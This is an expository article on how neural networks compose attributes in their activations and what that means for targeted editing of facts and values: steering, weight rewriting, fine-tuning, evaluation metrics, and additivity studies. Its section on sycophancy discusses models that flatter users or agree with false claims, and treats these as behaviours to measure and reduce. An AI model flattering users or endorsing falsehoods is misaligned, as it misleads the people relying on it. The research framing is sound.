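# Compositional structure in neural representations and the targeted editing of facts, values and goals

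## What is a targeted edit, and what counts as collateral change?

A targeted edit tries to change one thing in a trained neural network, such as a fact, a value, a goal or a skill, and leave everything else as it was. Most of the research concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model may name someone as prime minister who has since resigned, or praise every poem a user shows it, and training a new model from scratch is an expensive way to fix either fault. But the numbers inside a network each serve many purposes, so a change aimed at one behaviour tends to alter others. Some of these changes are welcome, because correcting one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. The rest are collateral damage, and how much of it an edit causes seems to depend on whether the network represents things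 as separable parts.

### Weights, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in many models, and each layer computes new lists from the old ones. Weights are the numbers that govern these computations. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. An activation is the list of numbers a layer computes for one input, so it varies with the input. Such a list is also a vector. For example, a list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, or the arrow from the origin to that point.

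Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (short for "multilayer perceptron", a small network in its own right) processes each token's activation separately. Neither block overwrites what came before. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as a sum:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

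The activation at any depth is therefore a running sum of terms from the model's blocks and layers. This sum follows from the model's design and proves little about meaning, because the design doesn't require colour, topic or tone to have separate terms.

Researchers usually compare two vectors using their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The dot product of (3, 4) and (1, 0) is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Dividing this by the lengths of both vectors, here 5 and 1, gives the cosine of the angle between them, 0.6. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

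One can use these tools to look for a direction in activation space along which an attribute varies. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use the simplest method. They average the activations from responses that contain flattery, do the same for responses that do not, and subtract one average from the other. The dot product of a new activation with the resulting vector is then a flattery score. Another method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

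### Three ways to make an edit

The lightest kind of edit is steering, which alters activations while the model runs. At a chosen layer the researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction for the attribute and α sets the strength; a negative α suppresses the attribute. All the weights stay in place, and the original model is back as soon as the addition stops. *Why Steering Works* (2026) puts steering and training into one algebraic family. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, the bias. Steering amounts to a change in the bias alone, whereas training changes the matrix too. It follows that a fixed steering vector gives every input the same push, relevant or not, while a change to the matrix can push some inputs hard and others hardly at all.

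Direct rewriting uses that selectivity. The editor calculates a change to a few weight matrices so that, for instance, the activation for "Eiffel Tower" retrieves Rome instead of Paris. Meng and colleagues change a single matrix in one layer, and choose the change that least disturbs the matrix's other associations. All other weights stay the same. The edit lasts until someone restores the old matrix.

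The third option is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples. The training procedure repeatedly calculates how to change each weight to make the desired output more likely, then adjusts it slightly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. A variant that needs less computing power, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices beside them, which the developer can later remove. In both cases the examples determine the edit, and nothing prevents the model's other behaviour from changing unless the developer adds examples or penalties to preserve it.

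Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare these options and rate steering as highly specific (little spillover into other behaviour) and easy to reverse, whereas fine-tuning tends to cause forgetting and drift. They call their ratings indicative and warn that overlapping representations can spread a steering effect. Later measurements suggest that the warning matters more than the rating, because steering often changed other behaviours even though it left the weights unchanged. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models along about fifty behaviours each and had another model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.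 Steering in random directions moved the scores by about 0.007 points.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Suppose an editor wants a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edit succeeds on its target if the model gives this answer to the edited question and to rewordings of it, such as "Where would I find the Eiffel Tower?"

If an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an entailed change is a further change that should follow, such as answering "Italy" when asked which country the tower is in. The model should also name the mayor of Rome when asked for the mayor of the tower's city, which takes two steps of reasoning. A collateral change is one that should not follow from the edit. The model should still place the Louvre in Paris, name Paris as the capital of France, and give the same height for the tower.

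Papers use different names for these measures. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists reliability (whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question), generalizability (whether it also does so when the question is reworded) and locality (whether unrelated answers stay the same). *SAKE* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound, adds portability (whether the edit spreads to connected knowledge). Meng and colleagues call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

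*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a targeted edit formally, using the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. After the edit, those probabilities should be close to a desired target on one set of questions and close to their earlier values on a second set. The same definition covers removing knowledge, with a neutral target in place of a corrected fact. The first set includes both the edited fact and its consequences, so the two must be scored separately to tell whether an edit reached beyond its own wording. Whether a changed answer counts as collateral depends on the edit. In the paper's example, an edit that makes Lyon the capital of France should also make "the Eiffel Tower is located in France's capital" false, though that sentence should stay true under most other edits.

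It can be hard to decide which answers an edit should change and which it should leave alone. An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't settle whether the tower was moved there or built there, or, if it was built there, what visitors to the 1889 Paris world's fair saw. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this problem is general, because revising a belief usually leaves several possible worlds open and philosophers have no agreed way to choose the most plausible one. Learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, for example, does not reveal whether both are American or both Canadian. Other consequences are matters of degree. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but it is unclear by how much. An edit in the usual test format also has no source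 or surrounding conversation to show how to interpret it. Benchmarks sensibly focus on clear cases, so a high score covers only the part of the problem on which people agree.

### Less flattery, the same kindness

With values, the disagreement starts earlier, over what the target is. A developer might want a model to flatter less but stay as kind as it was. Researchers classify flattery as sycophancy, a term that also covers agreeing with a user's false claims. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that they could raise or lower either flattering praise or false agreement with little effect on the other, so an edit against "sycophancy" has at least two possible targets. Their measure of praise does not separate deserved compliments from undeserved ones, so an edit that appears to cause no collateral change by that measure could still remove deserved praise, such as a compliment on a good essay.

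Suppose the edited model stops gushing over weak essays and also stops softening its criticism of them. Whether the second change is entailed or collateral depends on whether softened criticism is regarded as flattery or as tact, which no further measurement of the model can settle. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference that shows only in tone or in avoided criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The group's average ratings had a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18.

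The overlap may be in the behaviour itself as well as in the word. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for rating chatbot responses, reports that people respond well to one facet of sycophancy, excitement, but not to another, obsequiousness. It raises the possibility that the qualities that make a chatbot feel warm also make it sycophantic. Some side effects, however, are clearly unwanted. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering direction meant to reduce sycophancy captured agreement in general, and under neutrally worded prompts it cut agreement with correct claims about hard facts by 30 per cent.

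### Scoring an edit

An invented example shows how the measures relate. A tester writes 20 questions about the tower's location, 100 about the consequences of its move, and 1,000 about other matters, all of which the model answered correctly before the edit. Each entry is the number of answers that would be correct if the tower had moved.

| | Questions | No edit | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
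| Target | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Entailed | 100 | 0 | 50 | 97 |
| Unrelated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 970 | 500 |
| All questions pooled | 1,120 | 89.3% | 92.9% | 55.1% |
| Harmonic mean of the three rates | | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Edit A succeeds on the target, brings about half of what it entails and damages 3 per cent of the unrelated answers. Pooling all the questions into one score hides most of this. Even doing nothing scores 89.3 per cent, because the unrelated questions far outnumber the others. A single low rate pulls the harmonic mean down, so doing nothing scores poorly on it, as it should. But the harmonic mean gives Edit A the same score as Edit B, which damages half of everything else the model could answer. Meng and colleagues use a harmonic mean as their summary score, taken over the edited prompt, its rewordings and neighbouring facts. It leaves out entailed changes, so an edit that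 brought about none of them could still get full marks.

Even the figure of 3 per cent depends on which questions the tester chose. Damage concentrates close to the edit, so random facts are a poor test for it. If 50 of the 1,000 unrelated questions concern other sights in Paris, and all 30 errors fall among them, then the edited model gets 60 per cent of the questions about Paris sights wrong. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older language model, on single facts, its accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent. They also tested prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct. The model rated that answer likelier than the newly inserted one on 78 per cent of these prompts before fine-tuning and 40 per cent after. On the larger GPT-J, the same method inserted the new fact every time but left nearly 90 per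 cent of the neighbouring prompts wrong.

Published results can be as uneven as the invented ones. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for AlphaEdit, a method of direct rewriting, on 100 single edits, and averaging those scores would hide large differences between them. The new fact carried over to other names for the same subject every time. The edited model was right about logical consequences 21 per cent of the time, about one kind of two-step question 48 per cent of the time, and about another kind never. Of the facts about other relations, which should have stayed the same, 60 per cent did.

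Measuring collateral change also requires a control, because further training can disturb a model whatever it teaches, and a before-and-after comparison alone would attribute all of the damage to the intended edit. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models on conversations rewritten in a warmer tone. Errors on four sets of factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, while scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly held steady. To check that warmth was responsible, they trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and reliability stayed about level or improved. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control, training models on conversations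 from the same public source in their original tone. These models often lost as much accuracy as the warm ones, or more, which the paper attributes to the mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests. The results need not conflict, because the second study's training set was about ten times larger than the first's. A small training set may do harm mainly through its tone, and a large one mainly through its difference from the test.

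The hope for cleaner edits rests on the idea that an activation is a sum of terms, one for each attribute value present. This is called additive composition. If so, an editor could subtract the term for Paris and add the term for Rome, or shrink the term for flattery without changing the term for kindness. Does additive structure in activations make clean edits possible?

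## Do networks build activations by adding up separate attributes?

Suppose a network processes pictures of coloured shapes. If its activations are additive, then

activation(red square) = constant + term(red) + term(square)

and the same term for red appears again in the activation for a red circle. This is easy to test. Subtract the activation for a blue square from the one for a red square, and the constant and the term for square cancel, which leaves term(red) − term(blue). Red circle minus blue circle should leave the same vector. If it doesn't, part of the activation belongs to the combination and to neither attribute alone.

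Researchers disagree about whether each attribute that is added up has a direction or a bounded region. Both accounts are additive, but they imply different ways to edit activations.

### Attributes as directions

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found additive structure in word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software learned for individual words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", as if each pair differed by one term for gender. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which extends this idea to modern networks, an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, and each weight is the strength of one attribute in the input.

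Park and colleagues later gave the hypothesis a formal definition, which Xiong (2026) restates in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*. A direction represents a yes-or-no attribute if adding any positive multiple of it to an activation makes the attribute more likely without changing the probability of any causally separable attribute (one that can vary independently). The definition therefore requires a clean edit, so a direction that only predicts or strengthens an attribute doesn't qualify. Many of the steering directions that Ong and colleagues tested would probably fail, because they often changed other behaviours.

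Papers that invoke the hypothesis often mean different things by it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, separate four claims:

- changing an attribute shifts the activation by a constant vector;
- a linear probe can recover the attribute from the activation;
- the whole activation is a weighted sum of directions;
- an attribute occupies a flat subspace, which may be a plane or something larger instead of a line.

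Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the difference between the second and third with a network that represents "cat" and "happy" by directions that are not perpendicular. If cat is (1, 0) and happy is (0.6, 0.8), for example, the probe (1, −0.75) measures cat perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. But the probe points in a different direction from cat, so using it as a steering vector would make the activation more cat-like and also less happy.

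### More attributes than dimensions

A text can have far more attributes than an activation has dimensions, but at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions. The usual explanation is that networks use superposition, in which the directions overlap slightly. For instance, three directions spaced evenly around a plane have cosines of −0.5 with one another. The probe for the first attribute gives the correct value of 1 when only that attribute is present, but 0.5 when the second is present as well. Garg and colleagues call this error interference. It stays small when the directions are nearly perpendicular and few attributes are present at once. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

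Garg and colleagues work out how many. Let m be the number of attributes the network can represent and s the largest number present in any one input. For linear probes to recover every attribute with a small error, a number of dimensions proportional to

s² log m

is enough, and the paper proves that little less will do. Because m appears only inside the logarithm, the number of attributes can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number present at once is much more expensive, since doubling s roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. A more elaborate, non-linear readout needs only about s log(m/s) dimensions. These results establish what a network could store and leave open what trained networks do store.

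Researchers look for the directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. The results have often looked arbitrary, because two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn different dictionaries, and a broad feature in a small dictionary may split into narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer the strongest recent defence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations really are sparse sums of directions, and inputs are varied enough, the dictionary behind them is essentially unique. No other dictionary can describe every activation using fewer directions at a time, and a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many for some inputs. A small autoencoder should therefore find the most common attributes, and larger ones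 should find them again.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into single vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. Sparse autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, produced no shared directions in most comparisons and at most 15 per cent in the rest. Many of the autoencoders' directions are therefore not accidents of one training run. The test is weaker evidence that activations are sums of these directions, because every sparse autoencoder is built to describe activations as sparse sums, even if another description fits better.

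### Attributes as regions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) questions the directions account using evidence from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 cuts a picture into patches and computes an activation for each one. A sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions reconstructed these activations well, but the directions did not look like the nearly perpendicular set the hypothesis predicts. Some clustered together, others formed opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts, and a few position features were active in every image.

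The paper proposes regions instead, an idea from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as convex regions in spaces of qualities such as colour and weight. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, if two shades both count as red, so does every shade on the line between them.

The proposal uses three more terms. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex region that contains them, so the hull of a triangle's three corners is the filled triangle. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the original points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Archetypes are the extreme points that span such a hull, for example a typical rabbit, fox and cat in a region for animals. The Minkowski sum of two regions is the set of all sums of a point from the first and a point from the second. Adding a horizontal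 segment of length 3 to a vertical segment of length 2 gives a filled 3-by-2 rectangle.

The Minkowski representation hypothesis holds that a layer's activations form such a sum. The archetypes fall into groups, only a few groups are active for any one input, and each active group contributes a weighted average of its members:

activation = average of animal archetypes + average of position archetypes + average of depth archetypes

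This is still additive composition, but each term now has limits, unlike a direction, which can extend forever. A weighted average of animals can't be more rabbit-like than the rabbit archetype.

Part of the motivation comes from the attention block, which consists of several heads working side by side. To update one token, a head goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies each token's activation by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors.
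2. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with every token's key, which gives one score per token.
3. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total (the softmax function). The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value vector by its token's weight and adds up the products.

The last two steps make each head's output a weighted average of its value vectors, so the output lies in their convex hull. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), the output is (2.8, 0.8), which is inside the triangle with those values as corners. The block then multiplies each head's output by that head's own matrix. This transforms the triangle, but the output is still the same weighted average of its corners. The block adds the results from all its heads, so its output lies in the Minkowski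 sum of their transformed convex hulls.

The derivation is sound, but it does not fully establish the hypothesis, for two reasons. First, a head computes new value vectors for every input, so the corners change from one input to the next, whereas the hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes. Second, the MLP block also contributes to the activation, and its contribution need not be an average.

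Fel and colleagues describe their measurements on DINOv2 as preliminary, and each has other possible explanations. They first compared paths between pairs of activations. Straight lines soon left the region where real activations lie, while paths that hopped between near neighbours stayed close to it, as expected, since those paths run through real activations. The straight-line result counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and should contain every straight line between its points. The hypothesis fits this result only if different inputs use different groups of archetypes, so that the activations fill many separate sums with gaps between them. Activations lying on a curved surface would also produce this result.

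They next rebuilt the activations within each image as weighted averages of archetypes. About ten archetypes per image matched the sparse autoencoder's accuracy, even though weighted averages are much more constrained than free sums. However, the archetypes had an advantage because each image could have its own ten, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. Finally, archetypes tended to become active together in distinct clusters, as the hypothesis predicts if they come in groups.

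If the hypothesis is right, adding more of a direction first brings an activation closer to an archetype, then carries it past, out of the range the network normally produces. That would explain why stronger steering often stops helping or backfires. An editor should therefore stop adding the direction once the activation reaches the archetype.

The other consequence is that nobody can recover the parts uniquely from one layer's activations, because different sets of parts can produce the same total region. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, and also of two triangles that point in opposite directions. One analyst could conclude that the network has three attributes with two extreme values each, another that it has two attributes with three extreme values each, and more points from the hexagon wouldn't show who was right. By contrast, Peng and colleagues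 prove uniqueness for sparse directions. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers, which may reveal how the network assembled the sum.

There is some support for regions outside vision, though not for the full hypothesis. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into up to 32,000 cloud-shaped regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation around it. Some regions covered a theme such as films, others a single word in different contexts. The researchers steered by moving an activation h part of the way towards a region's centre c:

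h′ = (1 − α)h + αc, with α between 0 and 1

In most settings this beat steering with sparse-autoencoder features, typically by a factor of about two on a combined measure of coherence and how well the text expressed the concept. So having an end point seems to help. But the method describes an activation by the region it falls in and its offset from the centre, and doesn't add up contributions from separate groups of archetypes. The formula therefore shrinks everything in the original activation, including what the editor wanted to keep, and removes it all at α = 1. Moving only the animal term would require the decomposition that the hexagon argument puts in doubt.

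### What reliable generalisation would require

One can also ask what activations must look like if a network is to handle new combinations of familiar attributes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from a fixed network and a linear readout trained on top of it, using pictures that show only some of the possible combinations. They ask for three things:

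- **Divisibility:** the readout has room for every combination, so that some activation would count as a red square, another as a blue square, and so on.
- **Transferability:** a readout trained on any permitted subset of combinations classifies all the others correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every picture.

For attributes with two values each, and readouts trained by the standard method, the paper proves that activations meeting these demands must be additive and that the differences for separate attributes must be orthogonal. For example, term(red) − term(blue) must be at right angles to term(square) − term(circle). Conversely, additive activations with orthogonal differences are enough for this kind of generalisation.

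An example with two attributes and two dimensions shows why. The blue circle is at (0, 0), the blue square at (0, 1), the red circle at (2, 0) and the red square at (2, 1), forming a rectangle. Standard training tends towards the boundary that is as far as possible from both classes. Whichever three pictures the readout learns from, its boundary between blue and red is the vertical line x = 1, halfway between the blue and red pictures, so it classifies the fourth picture correctly.

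If the red square moves to (3, 1), the activations are no longer additive. A readout trained without the red square still puts the boundary at 1, but a readout trained without the red circle puts it at 1.5, so they classify points between 1 and 1.5 differently. Additivity is also not enough without right angles. If the blue square is at (1, 1) and the red square is at (3, 1), the four points form a slanted parallelogram. A readout trained without the red circle then puts its boundary at 2, exactly where the red circle lies, so it cannot classify the red circle.

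Uselis and colleagues also prove that k attributes need at least k dimensions (d ≥ k), however many values each attribute has. This bound applies when a linear readout must handle every possible combination of values. Superposition can pack many more attributes than dimensions into an activation without violating the bound, because it relies on most attributes being absent most of the time.

The theorem covers only two-valued attributes and linear readouts, and it assumes perfect stability, which the paper calls an idealisation. Real networks generalise imperfectly, so the theorem doesn't imply that they are additive, but it gives a standard to measure them against.

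Uselis and colleagues then measured additivity in three families of image networks: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, and DINO. They used sets of computer-generated and laboratory pictures that systematically vary attributes such as shape, size, colour and position. They estimated the term for red, for example, by subtracting the overall mean activation from the average activation for all red pictures. They then rebuilt each activation as the sum of its terms and computed R², the share of the variation that the sum explains. An R² of 1 would mean perfect additivity.

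The networks scored 0.4 to 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and every network beat the baseline on every dataset. This is partial additivity under rather favourable conditions, because the researchers had first discarded the parts of the activations that the attribute readouts didn't use. The angles between different attributes came closer to the ideal of 90 degrees. Vectors for different attributes had average cosines of about 0.09 to 0.12 (roughly 84 degrees), compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for vectors belonging to the same attribute. With random, untrained weights, the average cosine between different attributes was 0.32, so training evidently pushes attributes towards right angles.

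More additive networks also generalised better to new combinations of attributes. Readouts trained on 10 per cent of the combinations were more accurate on unseen ones when the network's R² was higher, and this held on all three datasets. The untrained network had the lowest R² and the lowest accuracy. Better training could improve additivity and generalisation independently, so the correlation doesn't prove that additivity causes the generalisation, but it is what we would expect from the theorem.

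### How additive are language models?

A plain sum of word terms would give "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" the same activation, because they contain the same words. This is called the binding problem, and it doesn't arise with pictures of single shapes. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, therefore test a sum whose terms combine each word with its role, such as "actor as subject" and "chef as object". They build each term by multiplying every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's vector, so a word keeps the same vector in both roles.

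They fitted such sums to sentences of this form, with 77 occupations and five verbs. The sums explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in three models that produce sentence vectors, and more than 60 per cent in three general language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. Editing an activation by replacing the term for one subject with the term for another affected the language models' predictions almost exactly as copying in the activation from a real sentence did, with correlations above 0.999. This is the best evidence for additivity in language models, because it shows that the terms affect the model's behaviour as well as a probe's output. However, the sentences were very simple, and there is little reason for the words to affect one another in a fixed template with interchangeable occupations.

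Words that change their function are a harder test. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and averaged each word's activations separately for its two uses. They split each average into four parts:

average for "walk" as a verb = overall mean + word term + class term + interaction

The word term is what "walk" has in common across both uses, and the class term is what all the verbs have in common. The interaction is whatever remains, and it would be zero if the terms added perfectly. The study covered six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, small by current standards, and repeated the analysis for nouns used as subjects and as objects. The shares at the deepest layer were as follows.

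| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word term | 65.7–84.6% | 82.8–90.4% |
| Class term | 3.9–7.8% | 5.0–9.8% |
| Interaction | 9.6–24.5% | 4.5–9.4% |

By this measure the averages are at least 75 per cent additive, and the word and class terms are almost perpendicular. The word term is the same in both uses, so only the class term and the interaction distinguish "walk" the verb from "walk" the noun, and the interaction is the larger of the two. An edit that swapped the noun term for the verb term would therefore produce less than half of the difference between the two uses. Even after Houghton and colleagues removed the word term and the shared noun–verb direction, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses 90 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

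The interaction was close to zero at the input and grew with depth, so the models create it as they process the sentence. Some of it may be unavoidable. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks on an artificial language that was additive by design. Purely linear networks could not develop an interaction, but networks with a standard non-linear step still developed a slight but detectable one in 45 per cent of runs at the widest setting, where chance alone would give 5 per cent.

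*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies suggesting that refusal and truthfulness also take up several dimensions each. These findings are evidence against the idea that every attribute is one direction, but they are compatible with additivity, because the term for Tuesday can be a point on a circle and still add to the terms for other attributes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) calls this arrangement a mixture of manifolds (curved lines or surfaces).

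The weekday circle is fairly additive. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The main direction for clock time was nearly perpendicular (88 degrees) to the plane of the weekday circle, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours fell outside that plane. Changing the surrounding text moved all seven days together without rotating the circle, as a separate term for context would.

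The same experiments show that a smooth shape can mislead someone editing activations. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the output changed little near each day and then switched quickly between days. Activations between days did not represent times of day or uncertainty between two days, and ordinary text did not produce them, so a vector halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday has no meaning of its own. Other attributes are continuous. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that a model represents the number of characters in a line of text along a smooth curve, and that 150 points on the curve can be closely reproduced by mixing two or three neighbouring features from a set of ten. The regions account would predict such mixtures of nearby landmarks, though directions can also describe the curve.

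Real models are therefore approximately additive, and how closely depends on the attribute. Day and clock time come close to separate terms, while the contribution of a word's grammatical class varies heavily with the word. The percentages above come from different measures and can't be ranked, but none of the direct tests found a perfect sum. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim, that every feature has its own universal and disentangled direction, "almost certainly false", and keeps the weaker claim that directions approximate some features over a useful range. That seems right, but the part a sum misses is not just noise, since in the noun and verb experiment it carried much of the information an editor would want to change.

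## If activations were perfectly additive, would edits be clean?

In the best case they would. Suppose that activations are exactly additive and that an editor wants a network to treat a red square as a blue one. The editor subtracts one term and adds another:

activation(red square) − term(red) + term(blue) = constant + term(blue) + term(square) = activation(blue square)

The edited activation is identical to the one a real blue square would produce. Later layers receive only this activation, so their output is identical too. In a language model, later layers also use other tokens' activations, so the editor has to make the swap at every token that carries the attribute.

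The swap works even if the colour and shape differences aren't at right angles. Let the constant be zero, term(red) = (3, 1), term(blue) = (1, 2), term(square) = (2, 2) and term(circle) = (0, 1). The colour difference, (−2, 1), and the shape difference, (2, 1), are about 127 degrees apart. Adding the colour difference to the red square, at (5, 3), still gives the blue square, at (3, 4). (The right angles that Uselis and colleagues derived have a different purpose, which is to let a readout trained on a few combinations work on the rest.) The editor doesn't need to know the separate terms or how later layers use colour, only the difference between the two colour terms, which the editor can get by subtracting the activations for a red and a blue picture that are otherwise the same.

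A swap is guaranteed to be clean only in the sense that it causes no changes beyond those the new input would have caused. If the network describes blue squares less accurately than red ones, replacing red with blue in its activations will make its descriptions less accurate too.

### A fixed push is not a swap

Steering usually adds the same vector to every activation, whatever its starting value. The vector (−2, 1) turns the red square into a blue one, but it moves the blue square from (3, 4) to (1, 5). That point contains the term for blue twice, minus the term for red, and no picture produces it. The guarantee doesn't cover how later layers will respond to such a point. To make a swap, the editor must first detect the current value and then add the matching difference.

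The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Cassano and colleagues on published methods that remove a concept from generated pictures by multiplying sparse-autoencoder features by a negative number. At typical strengths, between 45 and 100 per cent of the altered activations had lengths outside the normal range. Visible defects, as judged by a model, appeared in 43 to 61 per cent of the pictures, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for the unmodified generators. For one method, Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to find the patches that contained the concept, and replaced the activations of those patches. Defects fell from 57 to 16 per cent, so the features had located the concept well enough and most of the damage came from multiplying them.

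### Readouts that overlap

An editor often has no second value to swap in. To make a model flatter a little less, for example, they can only move its activations some distance along a direction. Unlike in a swap, whether other features stay unchanged then depends partly on the angles between their directions and the one being edited.

Take two attributes with directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and suppose that the network reads each attribute by taking the dot product of the activation with that attribute's own direction. Adding 2 along the first direction changes the readouts by

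- first attribute: (2, 0) · (1, 0) = 2
- second attribute: (2, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.2

The editor can correct for this by adding (2, −1.5) instead. The first readout still rises by 2, and the second changes by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. But the corrected edit has length 2.5, so it moves the activation further. In general, the length grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the directions. The factor is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. So an editor can in principle separate two attributes that a network represents almost identically, but the edit needed is so large that it may cause the kind of damage seen in the image generators.

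Whether an edit disturbs another attribute depends on the angle between the edit and that attribute's readout, which may point in a different direction from the attribute itself. If the network read the second attribute with (0, 1.25), the readout would give 1 for b and 0 for a, so the uncorrected edit would already be clean. Judging interference by the cosine between two steering vectors can therefore produce false positives and false negatives.

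Park and colleagues deal with this by changing how angles are measured. Their proposal, restated in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), replaces the ordinary dot product with an inner product that makes the directions of independently variable attributes perpendicular. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes this as an ideal setting in which steering could be lossless. For any two directions that aren't parallel, some inner product makes them perpendicular. But no inner product allows more mutually perpendicular directions than there are dimensions, so the ideal is unattainable under superposition, where a model represents more attributes than it has dimensions.

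### When no correction protects every attribute

Suppose three attributes are read out along three directions evenly spaced around a plane. An edit that changes neither the second nor the third readout must be perpendicular to both of their directions, and the only such vector in the plane is zero. The same happens in any number of dimensions once the directions of the protected readouts span the whole space. The editor then has to choose which attributes to protect.

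How bad is the damage to the others? Suppose the directions are random and have length 1. Place the first along the first axis, so that its cosine with any other direction is simply that direction's first coordinate. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so the mean squared cosine is

1/d

and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) expects the same scaling for many of the directions in networks with strong superposition. With 4,000 dimensions a typical cosine is 0.016, and an edit of length 2 moves another readout by only about 0.03.

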